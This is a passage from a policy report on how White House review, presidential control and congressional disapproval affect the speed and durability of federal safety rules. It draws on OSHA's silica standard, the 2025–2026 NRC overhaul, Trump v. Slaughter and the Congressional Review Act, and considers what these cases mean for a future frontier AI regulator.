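The agency can also withdraw its draft. The Center for Progressive Reform, a research group critical of OIRA, notes that a return requires a public letter but a withdrawal requires no explanation. Officials who want to avoid a public refusal therefore have a reason to prefer a withdrawal, or they can leave the draft under review. The Administrative Conference's *Improving the Timeliness of OIRA Regulatory Review* (2013) lists OIRA's reluctance to use return letters among the reasons that senior agency employees gave for long reviews.

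The 90 days begin only when the agency formally submits a draft, but OIRA reads some drafts earlier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking*. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported in 2003 that OIRA had said its influence can be greatest during this informal stage. Yet OIRA maintained that agencies had to document only the changes made during formal review. At a U.S. House hearing in the 2015–2016 Congress, a member recalled that OIRA's administrator, when asked for a list of rules under informal review, had asked what the member was referring to.

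### Silica from 1974 to 2017

Workers breathe crystalline silica when they cut or grind stone and concrete, and it can cause lung cancer. OSHA adopted its first exposure limit in 1971. Three years later the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a federal research agency, recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic meter of air. The Center for Public Integrity (2013) reported that the 1971 limit varied with the silica content of the dust and could be far higher than the one NIOSH recommended.

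OSHA set out to revise the silica limit in 1974 but did not begin serious work on it until 1997, according to the Center for Effective Government's *More American Workers Will Die as Silica Rule Delayed*. The work stalled between 2004 and 2008, and the Obama administration revived it in 2009. OSHA sent a draft proposal to OIRA on February 14, 2011.

The 90 days ran out in May 2011. After a year of review, Celeste Monforton, a George Washington University lecturer who followed the rule closely, said she knew of no other draft OSHA proposal that OIRA had held for so long, according to *Happy birthday, OMB review of crystalline silica* in the trade magazine Safety+Health. While the draft was under review, more than 30 industry groups met OIRA to discuss it, compared with at least seven from labor, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *White House Delayed Rule to Protect Workers from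 Harmful Silica Dust*. At one meeting, in March 2013, the American Foundry Society argued that a lower limit was unnecessary and would impose massive costs on metal casting, Bloomberg BNA reported.

OIRA finished its review of the proposed silica standard in August 2013, after 921 days. OSHA published the proposal on September 12, with an estimated cost of $1,242 a year for the average covered workplace. Employers could comply with simple measures such as wetting concrete before cutting it. OSHA extended the comment period twice, to February 11, 2014, giving the public five months to respond (OSHA, *Occupational Exposure to Crystalline Silica; Extension of Comment Period*, 2014).

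The final rule then went back to OIRA, and OSHA planned to publish it in February 2016, according to *New Silica Exposure Standard One Step Closer to Finalization*, a client note from the law firm Haynes Boone. OSHA published the rule that March, setting the limit at 50 micrograms and requiring employers to monitor exposure and offer medical checks.

White House review does not appear to have weakened the exposure limit, which matched what NIOSH had recommended in 1974. OIRA may have removed or softened smaller requirements in the 2011 draft. When Safety+Health asked in *The silica effect* what had happened during the two and a half years of review, Monforton said no one seemed to answer that question.

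Industry groups and unions both sued. In *North America's Building Trades Unions v. OSHA* (2017), the federal appeals court in Washington rejected every industry objection, including the claim that OSHA had not shown a significant risk. It sided with the unions on one point and told OSHA to reconsider its refusal to protect the pay and jobs of workers whose doctors advise them to avoid silica. The Trump administration postponed enforcement in construction by three months in 2017, then enforced the rule. The limit remained in force under President Biden.

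The rule survived a hostile change of government, but if OSHA had published it about three months later, the Congress elected in November 2016 could have cancelled it by a fast-track vote, which would have been harder to survive. OIRA's long hold on the rule had used up most of the time OSHA had to spare.

OIRA was still responsible for only part of the delay, most of which came before it received a draft. Its 921-day review took up about 13% of the time between 1997 and the final rule, and about 6% of the time since 1974. In 2012 a witness before the Senate HELP Committee, which handles labor policy, cited OSHA's estimate that the lower limit would prevent 60 deaths a year, and calculated that by 2015 the country would have lost the chance to prevent nearly 2,500 deaths. At that rate, about 150 of those deaths correspond to OIRA's review of the proposal.

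### Does procedure slow rules down?

OSHA is slow even compared with other agencies. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) covers the 58 significant standards that OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010. It measures time from when OSHA first announced the work in the *Federal Register* or, if there was no such announcement, from when the standard first appeared on OSHA's published agenda. The standards took an average of 93 months (seven years and nine months), ranging from 15 months to 19 years. On average, OSHA took 54 of the 93 months to publish a proposal.

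Officials and outside experts told GAO that procedural requirements, changing priorities and demanding judicial review all lengthened the process. Deadlines seemed to shorten it. The nine standards for which Congress or a court had set a timetable took 55 months on average, compared with about 100 for the rest. But Congress had also exempted at least three of the nine from steps such as public comment, which may explain part of the difference.

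OIRA review usually accounts for a small share of such delays. According to OIRA records used in Curtis Copeland's 2013 study for ACUS, reviews took an average of 50 days from 1994 to 2011, and the average never exceeded 62 days in any year. It rose to 79 days in 2012 and 140 in the first half of 2013. Reviews longer than 90 days rose from 68 in 2010 to 133 in 2012, according to the Center for Effective Government's *Shining a Light on Office of Management and Budget Rule Review Abuse*.

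Copeland also interviewed senior officials from 11 agencies and departments, who spoke anonymously. Some blamed White House concern about issuing costly or controversial rules in an election year. Others mentioned slow responses from other agencies, and several former OIRA officials pointed to a shortage of staff. The average review times can mislead because OIRA counts a review only when it ends, so clearing old cases raises the average even as the backlog shrinks. Between mid-May and mid-September 2013, OIRA cut the number of reviews that had lasted more than a year from 51 to 27, and the silica review was among those it finished.

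In *Ten Thousand Commandments 2026*, Clyde Wayne Crews (2026) of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favors less regulation, counts 449 rules that OIRA reviewed in 2025, 98 of them economically significant. He says that a review typically takes about two and a half months. For an AI rule, the rare long review matters much more than the average one. If the length of task that models can complete doubles every four months, it grows by about a third in 50 days and doubles seven and a half times in 921 days.

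The political scientists Yackee and Yackee have repeatedly tested the critics' claim that accumulated procedure slows rulemaking. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance* (2010), they measured the time from proposal to final rule across the federal government. Their data included 14,495 rules begun between 1988 and 2006, according to law professor Cary Coglianese's *In Search of Slowness* (The Regulatory Review, 2012). After controlling for budgets, deadlines and type of agency, they found that rules that went through White House review finished sooner than others, except among rules that had already been open for about 21 months.

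Yackee and Yackee suggest that agencies give more attention to rules that OIRA will review. But agency leaders may also push hardest for rules important enough to need review. In that case, reviewed rules could finish sooner even if review slowed each one down. Coglianese finds the evidence for a general slowdown thin and mentions a 1992 study of 150 environmental rules that found almost no link between White House review and the total time a rule took.

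In *Testing the Ossification Thesis*, Yackee and Yackee (2012) did find a slowdown over a longer period. They compared the Interior Department's notice-and-comment rules from 1950 through 1975 with those from 1976 to 1990, because critics say the slowdown began around the end of 1975. Among proposals that became final rules, the department finished about 90% within a year in the earlier period. In the later period, it finished about 65% within a year and took roughly two years to reach 90%. The share of all proposals that it eventually finished hardly changed, from nearly 89% to nearly 88%. Fewer than 1% of the finished rules took five years or more.

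The extra months may have led to fuller explanations, which give courts and voters much more to evaluate. The average final rule from the National Park Service, part of the Interior Department, grew from 849 words to 4,014, partly because the agency had to answer public comments. In one 1959 notice, officials wrote only that they had considered "all relevant matters presented".

Richard Pierce, a law professor, rejected the study's conclusion in *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (2012). In a summary for the GW Regulatory Studies Center, he argued that people who know an agency's work are the best judges of whether it takes too long, and that a great many of them describe delay as a serious problem. Their accounts can reveal problems that databases miss, but specialists who want more rules may also be quick to blame procedure. Newer evidence from the states favors the study's conclusion. In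 *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, Yackee and Yackee (2025) surveyed 1,460 leaders of state agencies and concluded that fears about oversight blocking rules may be exaggerated.

The silica case shows why both sides can describe the same system accurately. Each study measures from a different starting point, and OIRA's long review falls outside the period measured in two of them.

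| Study | Start and end of the clock | What the method records for silica |
|---|---|---|
| GAO | Public start of work to final rule | Left out of the average, because OSHA had not finished by 2010 |
| Copeland for ACUS | Formal submission to end of White House review | 867 days and still open in June 2013 |
| Yackee and Yackee (2010) | Proposal to final rule | About 30 months, if applied to silica, excluding all 921 days of the first review |

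Agencies themselves cause some delay. In a memorandum issued with the 1993 order, President Clinton complained that one agency could describe its internal review only with an 18-foot flow chart. Mills (2019) found in *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review* that economically significant rules took less time when an agency closely involved a wider range of staff. An AI regulator could do the same without new legislation.

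Officials may also choose to wait. Rachel Potter, a political scientist, argues in *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking* (2017) that agencies hurry to lock in rules when the political climate suits them and delay them when it does not. A review of her book from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, cites an environmental rule that would have slightly raised gasoline prices, which the administration held until after the 2012 election. The White House called the timing a coincidence, but seven administration officials confirmed that politics played a part.

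The 2012 election can explain only part of the delay to the silica rule. OSHA sent the proposal to OIRA at the White House 21 months before the election and got it back nine months after. An administration worried about attacks from industry had a reason to hold the rule during the campaign. However, OIRA had already missed its review deadline by May 2011, a year and a half before the election.

### The case for White House review

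Supporters of White House review think the president should control what agencies do because voters elect the president but not agency officials. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) can stop two departments from issuing conflicting rules, and its economists give what President Obama called a "dispassionate and analytical 'second opinion'" on an agency's work. The Administrative Conference of the United States has backed presidential review for these reasons since the 1980s, but has also urged OIRA to finish on time. It proposed that OIRA either return a draft or explain the delay publicly within 180 days.

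Coordination would matter for frontier AI, since the Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security departments could all claim a role. Reviewing a testing rule's costs could also help it survive in court. The silica rule survived in court, but OSHA already had to prove a significant risk to satisfy the judges, and no public evidence shows that the last two years of OIRA's review strengthened its proof.

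The silica review weakens the argument that White House review makes rulemaking accountable. An elected official was in charge throughout, since President Obama could have released the draft on any of the 921 days. But neither he nor OIRA publicly explained the delay, and OIRA never had to give a written reason because it never returned the draft. Supporters and opponents of a safer limit therefore could not tell whether the president was weighing the evidence or waiting for the election. ACUS's 180-day rule would have required an explanation by August 2011.

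### Delay and unequal access

The legal scholar Steinzor (2012) calls White House review a "relentless gauntlet" for health, safety and environmental rules. Critics say industry uses the review to reopen arguments it has lost at the agency. Haeder and Yackee (2015) observe in *Influence and the Administrative Process* that anyone may lobby OIRA during a review, though many people do not know this. Companies with Washington offices are more likely to know. At OIRA's meetings on the silica standard, industry groups outnumbered labor groups by more than four to one.

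Industry still did not get a higher exposure limit, but it may have gained time, which is valuable in itself to a company that would otherwise have to buy equipment.

According to ProPublica, the Center for Progressive Reform found that 84% of the EPA's proposed rules from 2001 to 2011 contained changes that OIRA had suggested, compared with 65% at other agencies. These figures count a corrected table the same as a weakened limit, so they do not show whether the changes benefit industry.

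The criticism is strengthened by Chemnick (2025), *White House wrote half of EPA's cost-benefit analysis for climate rule rollback*, which reported that White House staff had written almost half of the economic analysis for a proposal to stop regulating greenhouse gas emissions. A White House office cannot give an independent second opinion on analysis that the White House wrote. Emails and drafts from the review revealed the staff's role, so the record of exchanges between the agency and the White House did help the public, but only after the proposal was released.

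In October 2025, OIRA also limited its review of most deregulatory actions to 28 days, according to JD Supra's *Speeding Up Deregulation*. The limit for a new safety requirement is still ordinarily 90 days. A president could therefore get the repeal of a testing rule through OIRA in less than a third of the time allowed for the original. White House review would offer the rule little protection, though public comment and the courts would still slow the repeal.

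### Do reviewed rules last longer?

None of the studies of speed tracks rules after publication, so they cannot show whether review makes rules last. Counting the reviewed rules that survive a change of government would be misleading if review had already removed the rules least likely to last.

Suppose agencies draft 100 rules, of which 60 are uncontroversial and 40 face strong opposition. After a change of government, 90% of the uncontroversial rules and half of the contested ones survive. Now suppose that OIRA blocks 30 of the contested drafts and changes nothing else.

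| | Without review | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Rules issued | 100 | 70 |
| Rules still in force after the change | 74 | 59 |
| Survivors as a share of rules issued | 74% | 84% |
| Survivors as a share of drafts | 74% | 59% |

In this invented example, review raises the apparent survival rate by ten points, but no rule lasts longer and 15 fewer rules end up in force. Whether that is a loss depends on the quality of the blocked drafts, which the survival rate doesn't measure.

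Real agencies make the problem worse by anticipating it. Cohen's *OIRA Avoidance* argues that review is burdensome and slow enough to give agencies a reason to avoid it altogether. Yackee and Yackee acknowledged in 2012 that agencies might decide not to propose controversial rules, and that their own study's data could not test for this. An agency can also publish a weaker rule that its opponents see no need to repeal. That rule would count as durable from publication, even though the agency had already dropped its main requirement.

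A fairer count would start with the drafts that agencies first discuss with OIRA and compare them with the rules in force years later. Researchers cannot do this for most rules because the informal stage leaves few written records. A frontier AI law could make this comparison possible for its own rules by requiring the regulator to publish the first draft it sends to the White House and the date it sent it.

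The silica standard does not settle whether White House review makes rules more durable. It was strongly contested, kept its limit through review, and outlasted the president who issued it, as supporters of review would hope. But the ergonomics rule, another OSHA standard that went through OIRA, lasted only months before Congress cancelled it. The silica rule also had a strong scientific record and a favorable court ruling, either of which could explain its survival by itself. Experts told GAO that when OSHA concentrated on one standard, it neglected several others that had been priorities. A count of surviving rules would not include any protections workers lost this way.

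## White House review of the nuclear safety regulator

During the silica review, the president's staff delayed a rule that OSHA wanted to issue. President Trump used his control over rulemaking to speed up rules at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, by ordering it to rewrite its regulations within 18 months. The NRC finished some of the new rules quickly, but several of them narrowed or removed safety checks.

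### Why Congress separated safety from promotion

Until 1975, the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and decided whether reactors were safe. Critics argued that officials who wanted the industry to grow could not judge its safety impartially. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission. It gave development work to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy, and safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

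Congress gave the NRC five commissioners with staggered five-year terms and allowed no more than three from one party. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent and chose the chair, but could dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The NRC also published its rules without sending them to OIRA for White House review.

The nuclear industry came to see the NRC as too slow. Joe Dominguez, who runs the largest US reactor operator, called regulatory delay the industry's biggest problem, according to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*. By the White House's count, the government authorized 133 civilian reactors between 1954 and 1978, but only two new ones have entered commercial operation since. The NRC can't be responsible for the whole decline, because new plants are very expensive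 to build and have had to compete with cheap natural gas.

### The two executive orders of 2025

Executive Order 14215, issued in February 2025, requires independent agencies to send their significant proposed and final rules to OIRA before publication. In the order, the White House argued that officials with vast executive power must answer to an elected president.

On May 23, 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14300, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*. It gave the NRC nine months (until February 23, 2026) to propose its new rules and 18 months (until November 23, 2026) to finish them. The NRC had to work with the president's budget office and with a team from DOGE, Trump's cost-cutting initiative. Because OIRA is part of the budget office, the same office could help shape a rule and then review it.

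The order also gave the NRC 18 months to decide on new reactor licenses and 12 months to decide whether existing plants can stay open, according to POWER's *How Trump's EO 14300 Is Reshaping NRC Nuclear Licensing and Regulation* (2026). It called for the NRC to weigh economic and national security benefits alongside safety, and set a goal of quadrupling US nuclear capacity by 2050.

When Trump signed the order, the White House said it would not remove any commissioner. Three weeks later Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner, who said the president had given no cause. In January 2026 Trump made Ho Nieh, a former NRC inspector, chairman.

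### What the NRC finished by November 2026

The NRC missed the first deadline for most of its proposals. *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, an NRC list last updated in March 2026, shows that the earliest proposal still open for comment dated from March 3 and that the agency planned to publish most of the others in April or later. OIRA was not the main cause of the delay. The NRC formally sent it the radiation proposal on May 20, almost three months after the proposal's publication deadline, although OIRA may have seen drafts earlier.

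In March, officials still said they would meet the November deadline, according to Nuclear News' *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (2026). By May 20, the NRC had finished five of 27 planned rules and proposed seven more. The table shows the main rules it completed or published in final form between the order and the deadline, including three it had begun before the order.

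| Rule | On the NRC's list for the order | Final rule | Days at OIRA | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunset Rule | Yes | January 8, 2026 | No review listed | Conditional expiry dates for some requirements, including aircraft impact assessments |
| Part 53, for advanced reactors | No | March 25, 2026 | 26, for the final draft | A new, optional route to a license |
| Environmental exclusions | No | In force April 29, 2026 | 140, for the final draft | No environmental assessment for many routine approvals |
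| Generic environmental review | No | In force May 26, 2026 | 117, for the final draft | Shared findings replace many studies of individual projects |
| Previously tested reactors | Yes | October 2026 | 11, for the proposal | Applicants can reuse data from federal demonstration reactors |
| Contested hearings | Yes | November 3, 2026 | No review listed | Strict deadlines for hearings and less disclosure |
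| Safety advisory committee | Yes | November 17, 2026, to take effect in February 2027 | Review began August 28 | Fewer subjects for expert review |

The largest proposals were further behind. On September 1, twelve weeks before the November 23 deadline, none of them had gone back to OIRA for the second review. OIRA's first review took 41 days for the radiation proposal, 41 for reactor licensing and siting, 23 for security, 56 for microreactors and 104 for environmental reviews. Seven narrower proposals, on subjects such as medical uses and transport packages, took between 15 and 78 days. Whether the NRC finished the largest rules by the deadline is unconfirmed. On November 23 it published guidance on the previously tested reactors, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

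These review times come from the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) Tracker* (2026). The alliance, a nonprofit that supports new reactors, reports an average of 70 days, but the tracker's figures produce that average only if four reviews that were still open are included. The 20 finished reviews averaged 63 days, and half of them took less than 50 days.

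OIRA reviewed the president's rules faster than the others. The 16 finished reviews of rules on the NRC's list averaged 48 days, compared with 124 days for the four finished reviews of other rules. However, three of those four began in 2025, when OIRA had just started reviewing NRC rules, so inexperience may explain part of the gap. Only six of the 17 finished reviews that began in 2026 took 28 days or less, the limit OIRA had set for most deregulatory actions.

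A rule that the White House does not consider urgent can still wait a long time for review. By September 1, OIRA had held the NRC's final rule on the use of credit ratings for 358 days, and the subject had been on the NRC's docket since 2017.

### Part 53 and the effect of a presidential deadline

In 2019, Congress told the NRC to write a licensing framework for advanced reactors of any type and set the timetable. The older rules were written for large reactors cooled by ordinary water and suited new designs poorly. The NRC proposed the new framework, Part 53, in 2024 and approved the final version on March 25, 2026, about seven years after the mandate. OIRA's review took 26 days, about 1% of that time.

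The rule on previously tested reactors took about 17 months from the president's order to the final text. The NRC proposed it in April 2026, received 136 different comments and finished it in October. Part 57, a proposed framework for microreactors, is more comparable to Part 53 because it also creates a new kind of license. The NRC proposed Part 57 within a year of the order, whereas Part 53 had taken about five years to reach that stage.

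Presidential control can therefore speed rules up, but the comparison exaggerates the effect. The tested-reactor rule is a narrow change to existing procedures. Part 57 covers only small reactors, which the proposal limits to 10 metric tons of nuclear material, and its drafters could build on years of work for Part 53. The NRC was also in less of a hurry with Part 53, because Congress had given it until the end of 2027. The agency finished about 21 months early, perhaps partly because of Trump's order, but the Part 53 proposal was already public when he took office.

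A short deadline may have mattered more than White House control. OSHA, too, finished its rules much sooner when Congress or a court had set a timetable. Congress could give an AI regulator 18 months to finish a rule without giving the president any new power over it. But besides setting a deadline, a president can choose the chairman, make a rule a priority at OIRA and replace officials who resist. He can use the same powers to stall a rule he dislikes.

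### Safety checks that the NRC dropped or narrowed

The most contested change concerns the ALARA ("as low as reasonably achievable") principle, which requires a plant already below the legal limit on radiation doses to reduce them further if it can do so at reasonable cost. The principle fits the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that any dose adds cancer risk in proportion to its size. Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to replace both with what the White House called science-based limits.

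The proposed Part 53 would have required reactor operators to keep public doses from radioactive releases as low as reasonably achievable. The final rule drops this requirement, though it does require operators to control releases and monitor the environment, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). The NRC told commenters that a reference to Part 20, its general radiation rules, was enough.

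The radiation proposal would also change Part 20. ABC News' *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (2026) reported that the proposal would eliminate a principle that has guided US radiation protection for 50 years. The NRC pointed to Part 20 as a protection when it finished Part 53. If the NRC adopts the proposal, Part 20 will lose the same duty, which a reader of either rule alone could miss.

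Scientists find it hard to measure the harm from very small radiation doses, so ending ALARA might save operators money on precautions that may be unnecessary, with little effect on health. It would also shift the risk of error from operators to workers and neighbors, who would bear more of any harm that scientists have failed to detect.

The NRC also narrowed the work of its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts that Congress established in 1957. The committee would no longer routinely review license renewals, assess the NRC's safety research every three years or formally recommend new rules, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026). Its chairman, Greg Halnon, described the change as consistent with its mission. The NRC estimated the total savings at $16.1 million.

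Public comment moderated some of the changes. The NRC dropped proposals from the hearing rule to limit representation by non-lawyers and to make challengers argue their whole case at the outset, according to National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). Critics of the tested-reactor rule, including the Union of Concerned Scientists, worried that military test data might be classified and that demonstration reactors might meet different standards. The NRC added a subsection confirming that its safety standards still applied, as FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported.

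Those standards depend on staff who can check an application. Bradley Crowell, an NRC commissioner, told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "most experienced folks" and would replace them with interns and fellows. The White House budget for 2027 would cut nearly 200 more jobs. The NRC may therefore have fewer experts, and faster rules may give them less time to find a mistake in a reactor design.

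### Trump v. Slaughter and a new AI regulator

In March 2025, Trump fired the two Democratic members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law. He did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct, although the statute required it. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for the president in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must be able to dismiss anyone who uses it on his behalf. The Court held that the FTC exercises executive power because it issues binding rules, investigates companies and sues them. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), which had allowed Congress to protect FTC commissioners from dismissal and had supported the design of later independent agencies.

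The ruling did not concern the NRC, but the NRC also writes binding rules, grants licenses and punishes violations, so its commissioners' protection from removal would probably fail if one of them sued. The Court left open whether the Federal Reserve and certain specialized courts are different. It also left intact the idea that Congress may protect members of a body that uses no executive power.

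An AI regulator that could issue rules, fine developers or halt a model would almost certainly fall under the ruling. Congress could still give its heads fixed terms and require the Senate to confirm them, but could not stop a president from firing them over a policy disagreement. The ruling changes little for the regulator proposed in the FRONTIER Act, who would already work inside the Commerce Department.

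Congress might try to protect a scientific panel that tests models and publishes the results but cannot forbid a release. Officials would find it harder to hide a dangerous result if the panel did not depend on the president. The Court has not said whether it would accept such a panel, and someone the president could dismiss would still decide whether to act on its findings. Congress could also write the most important safety duties into the statute, so that neither the president nor the regulator could remove them alone.

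### Should an elected president answer for safety rules?

As with White House review, the main argument for presidential control is that voters elect the president. The Court drew on Alexander Hamilton's view that dividing executive power among several people conceals their faults. Pacific Legal Foundation's *Supreme Court rules for presidential removal power in Trump v. Slaughter* also argues that accountability requires the power to remove officials. The NRC's overhaul supports this argument better than the silica review does. Trump signed a public order with stated reasons and deadlines, so voters know whom to credit or blame for the overhaul's general direction.

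They know less about individual rules. In June 2026 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, which supports the reforms, asked the commissioners to discuss the rulemaking at a public meeting. The NRC (2026) replied by pointing to the comment periods and public meetings it was already holding. Staff can answer questions at such meetings, but commissioners would have to explain their own votes.

The case for an independent regulator is that the same body should not both promote nuclear power and judge its safety, a conflict Congress tried to remove in 1974. A president who has promised to quadruple nuclear capacity now also controls the agency that judges its safety. He can claim credit for new reactors while in office, but an accident caused by a weak rule may happen decades later, when voters can no longer hold him accountable. Justice Sotomayor argued in her dissent that the Constitution allows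 Congress to limit the grounds for dismissal, as Common Dreams' *Supreme Court Gives Trump 'King-Like' Power to Purge Independent Agencies* (2026) reported.

Defenders of presidential control argue that independent officials also respond to pressure. The Court said that freedom from the president often makes an agency more subservient to Congress. An overcautious regulator can also do harm without being held accountable, if it blocks a safe reactor that would have replaced a coal plant. Both points are reasons to make a regulator meet deadlines and explain its decisions, but neither removes the conflict of interest. Congress can impose these requirements whether or not the president controls the regulator.

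The conflict between promotion and safety would be similar for frontier AI if a president treated American leadership in the technology as a national goal. After *Slaughter*, Congress can no longer rely on commissioners protected from removal to manage that conflict. Publishing test results, the reasons for each change to a safety rule, and a record of what the White House altered would at least let outsiders see when promotion had affected a safety decision.

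### How long might the 2026 rules last?

None of the new rules has been through a change of president, which will come by January 2029. Courts may strike some down before then. The advisory committee rule could also be delayed, because the NRC issued it as a direct final rule, a shortcut for changes an agency expects nobody to oppose. It will take effect on February 1, 2027, unless the NRC receives significant adverse comments by December 17, 2026. A bill that has passed the House would write the change into law, making it harder for a later president to reverse.

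The next president could use the same powers as Trump to order another rewrite, dismiss commissioners and direct the work through OIRA. The NRC would still have to take comments on a repeal and defend it in court. Part 53 may last longer than the radiation changes because Congress asked for it and the NRC developed it under presidents of both parties. Companies that design reactors around it will also have a reason to defend it.

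A rule can still have effects after its repeal if the agency issued licenses under it. On December 1, 2026, Congress passed a bill that generally bars agencies from revoking permits for fully authorized projects, according to National Law Review's *Diving into BAAJA* (2026). It is unclear whether the bill protects reactor licenses, and its exceptions include any action taken under an applicable law or regulation. If it does protect them, a later NRC could tighten its standards for new reactors but find it harder to apply them to reactors already licensed under the 2026 rules.

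## Congressional disapproval of rules, from ergonomics to 2026

A future president who wants to undo the nuclear rules of 2026 will normally need a new round of rulemaking. Congress can cancel a recent rule more quickly under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, which requires no public comment, if the president signs the resolution. Congress used this power 20 times before 2025 and 22 times in 2025. A rule's publication date largely determines whether the next Congress can cancel it this way.

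### From submission to signature

An agency must send each new rule to both chambers of Congress and to GAO, Congress's auditor, before the rule can take effect. A "major" rule normally cannot take effect until 60 days after Congress receives it or the *Federal Register* publishes it, whichever is later. OIRA decides which rules are major, including those likely to affect the economy by $100 million or more a year and those likely to significantly harm competition or innovation. A testing rule for frontier models would probably qualify.

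The Congressional Review Act lets the president waive the waiting period by executive order when a rule is needed for national security or to address an imminent threat to health or safety. The rule then takes effect sooner, but Congress can still cancel it.

A member of either chamber has 60 days, not counting longer recesses, to introduce a joint resolution of disapproval. The Act sets the resolution's wording, which cancels the whole rule, so members cannot remove one provision and keep the rest. In 2002 the Congressional Research Service identified one problem with the Act as members' reluctance to reject a large rule over one part.

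In the Senate, the resolution goes to a committee. If the committee has not acted 20 days after Congress receives the rule and the *Federal Register* publishes it, 30 senators can petition to remove the resolution from the committee. The full Senate then debates for no more than ten hours and decides by simple majority, so opponents cannot use a filibuster to require 60 votes. The Act creates no similar fast-track procedure in the House.

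The Senate shortcut expires after 60 session days (days on which the Senate meets). In June 2026 it expired for a resolution against the management plan for a national monument in Utah. The sponsors lacked the 60 votes they needed without it, according to *Effort to Repeal Grand Staircase-Escalante Management Plan Fails in Congress*, a statement from the environmental group NRDC.

If the president signs the resolution, the law treats the rule as though it had never taken effect. The agency may not reissue it in "substantially the same" form unless a later statute specifically authorizes that. If the president vetoes the resolution, the rule stands unless Congress overrides the veto.

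If Congress receives a rule with fewer than 60 session days left in the Senate, or 60 legislative days left in the House, the rule gets a new review period in the next session, starting on the 15th day that each chamber meets. After an election, a different majority may vote on the rule and a different president may sign the disapproval resolution.

A rule that survives congressional review gains no legal protection, because the Act forbids courts and agencies to infer Congress's intentions from its failure to cancel a rule. Supporters hope that review builds consent, but a court hearing a developer's challenge to the testing rule could not treat Congress's silence as acceptance.

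### The ergonomics rule

Late in President Clinton's term, OSHA issued its ergonomics rule to prevent workplace injuries from repetitive motion, heavy lifting and awkward postures. In 2001 Republicans controlled both chambers and the presidency, and they made it the first rule cancelled under the Congressional Review Act. OSHA took about ten years on average to develop a standard at the time, while the Act limited Senate debate on cancelling one to ten hours.

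For years the ergonomics resolution looked like an exception. The Administrative Conference of the United States counted more than 61,000 rules, about 1,100 of them major, that agencies had reported to Congress since 1996. Members had introduced 78 resolutions against 53 rules, and only the ergonomics resolution had passed. The Conference suggested that its passage might be unique.

The silica standard, which OSHA also wrote over industry's objections, came out just early enough to avoid a fast-track vote. The ergonomics rule covered a much wider range of workplaces and therefore had more opponents, so publication dates alone cannot explain the different outcomes. But its opponents needed only a Senate majority to repeal it, while repealing the silica rule through ordinary legislation would have taken 60 votes.

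### When cancellations happen

In 2017 Congress began using the Act more often. The table combines counts from The Regulatory Review's *The Weaponization of the Congressional Review Act in 2025* (2026) with the one signing confirmed for 2026.

| Year | Actions cancelled | Administration that issued them |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 1 | Clinton |
| 2017–2018 | 16 | Obama (15), Trump (1) |
| 2021 | 3 | Trump |
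| 2025 | 22 | Biden |
| 2026, to early December | At least 1 | Biden |
| Total | At least 43 | |

Trump had signed 38 of the first 42 disapproval resolutions enacted, according to Ballotpedia's *Trump signs more Congressional Review Act resolutions in 2025* (2025). These resolutions cancelled a tiny share of the more than 109,000 rules that agencies issued between 1996 and March 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Congressional Review Act*. Congress disapproved one in about 1,100 major rules during the period that ACUS studied. These averages are a poor guide to the risk for a contested rule, because they include thousands of routine rules that nobody wanted to cancel.

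The cancellations cluster after the presidency changes parties, which has happened five times since 1996. Each time, the new president's party also controlled both chambers of Congress. In 2009, however, a Democratic Congress and President Obama had the same opportunity and cancelled nothing.

In 2017, Congress also cancelled a rule that concerned technology companies. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had adopted its broadband privacy rule in the last months of the Obama administration. The rule would have required internet providers to get customers' permission before using or sharing sensitive information such as browsing histories. After Congress cancelled it, a later commission could not simply adopt the same rule again.

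Thirteen of the 22 cancellations in 2025 followed the ordinary procedure and applied to rules that the Biden administration had submitted to Congress after the late-term window opened on August 16, 2024. According to the dates in *Congressional Review Act Resolutions Signed in 2025* (Jones and Revesz, 2026), nine of the 13 rules came after the November election, and one appeared in the *Federal Register* the day after Trump's inauguration. The 13 include a rule on large digital payment apps and another on tax reporting by cryptocurrency brokers.

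Five of the 13 rules came late in Biden's term partly because advocacy groups had sued to speed them up and won court-enforced deadlines that fell near its end. The agencies issued the rules, Congress cancelled them, and the reissue ban now restricts what the agencies can do next. Deadlines can speed rules up, as they did at OSHA, but a deadline in the autumn of an election year can leave a rule worse off than if it had none.

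The Biden administration protected its most important rules by finishing them earlier in 2024. Congress cancelled only two of the more than 100 major rules that were issued during the late-term window and had no court deadline, according to The Regulatory Review. The article credits OIRA, which let each rule proceed only after judging how likely Congress was to cancel it. Richard Revesz, who co-wrote the article, ran OIRA at the time, so he is assessing his own work. The figure also leaves out any rule that OIRA held back because Congress seemed likely to cancel it.

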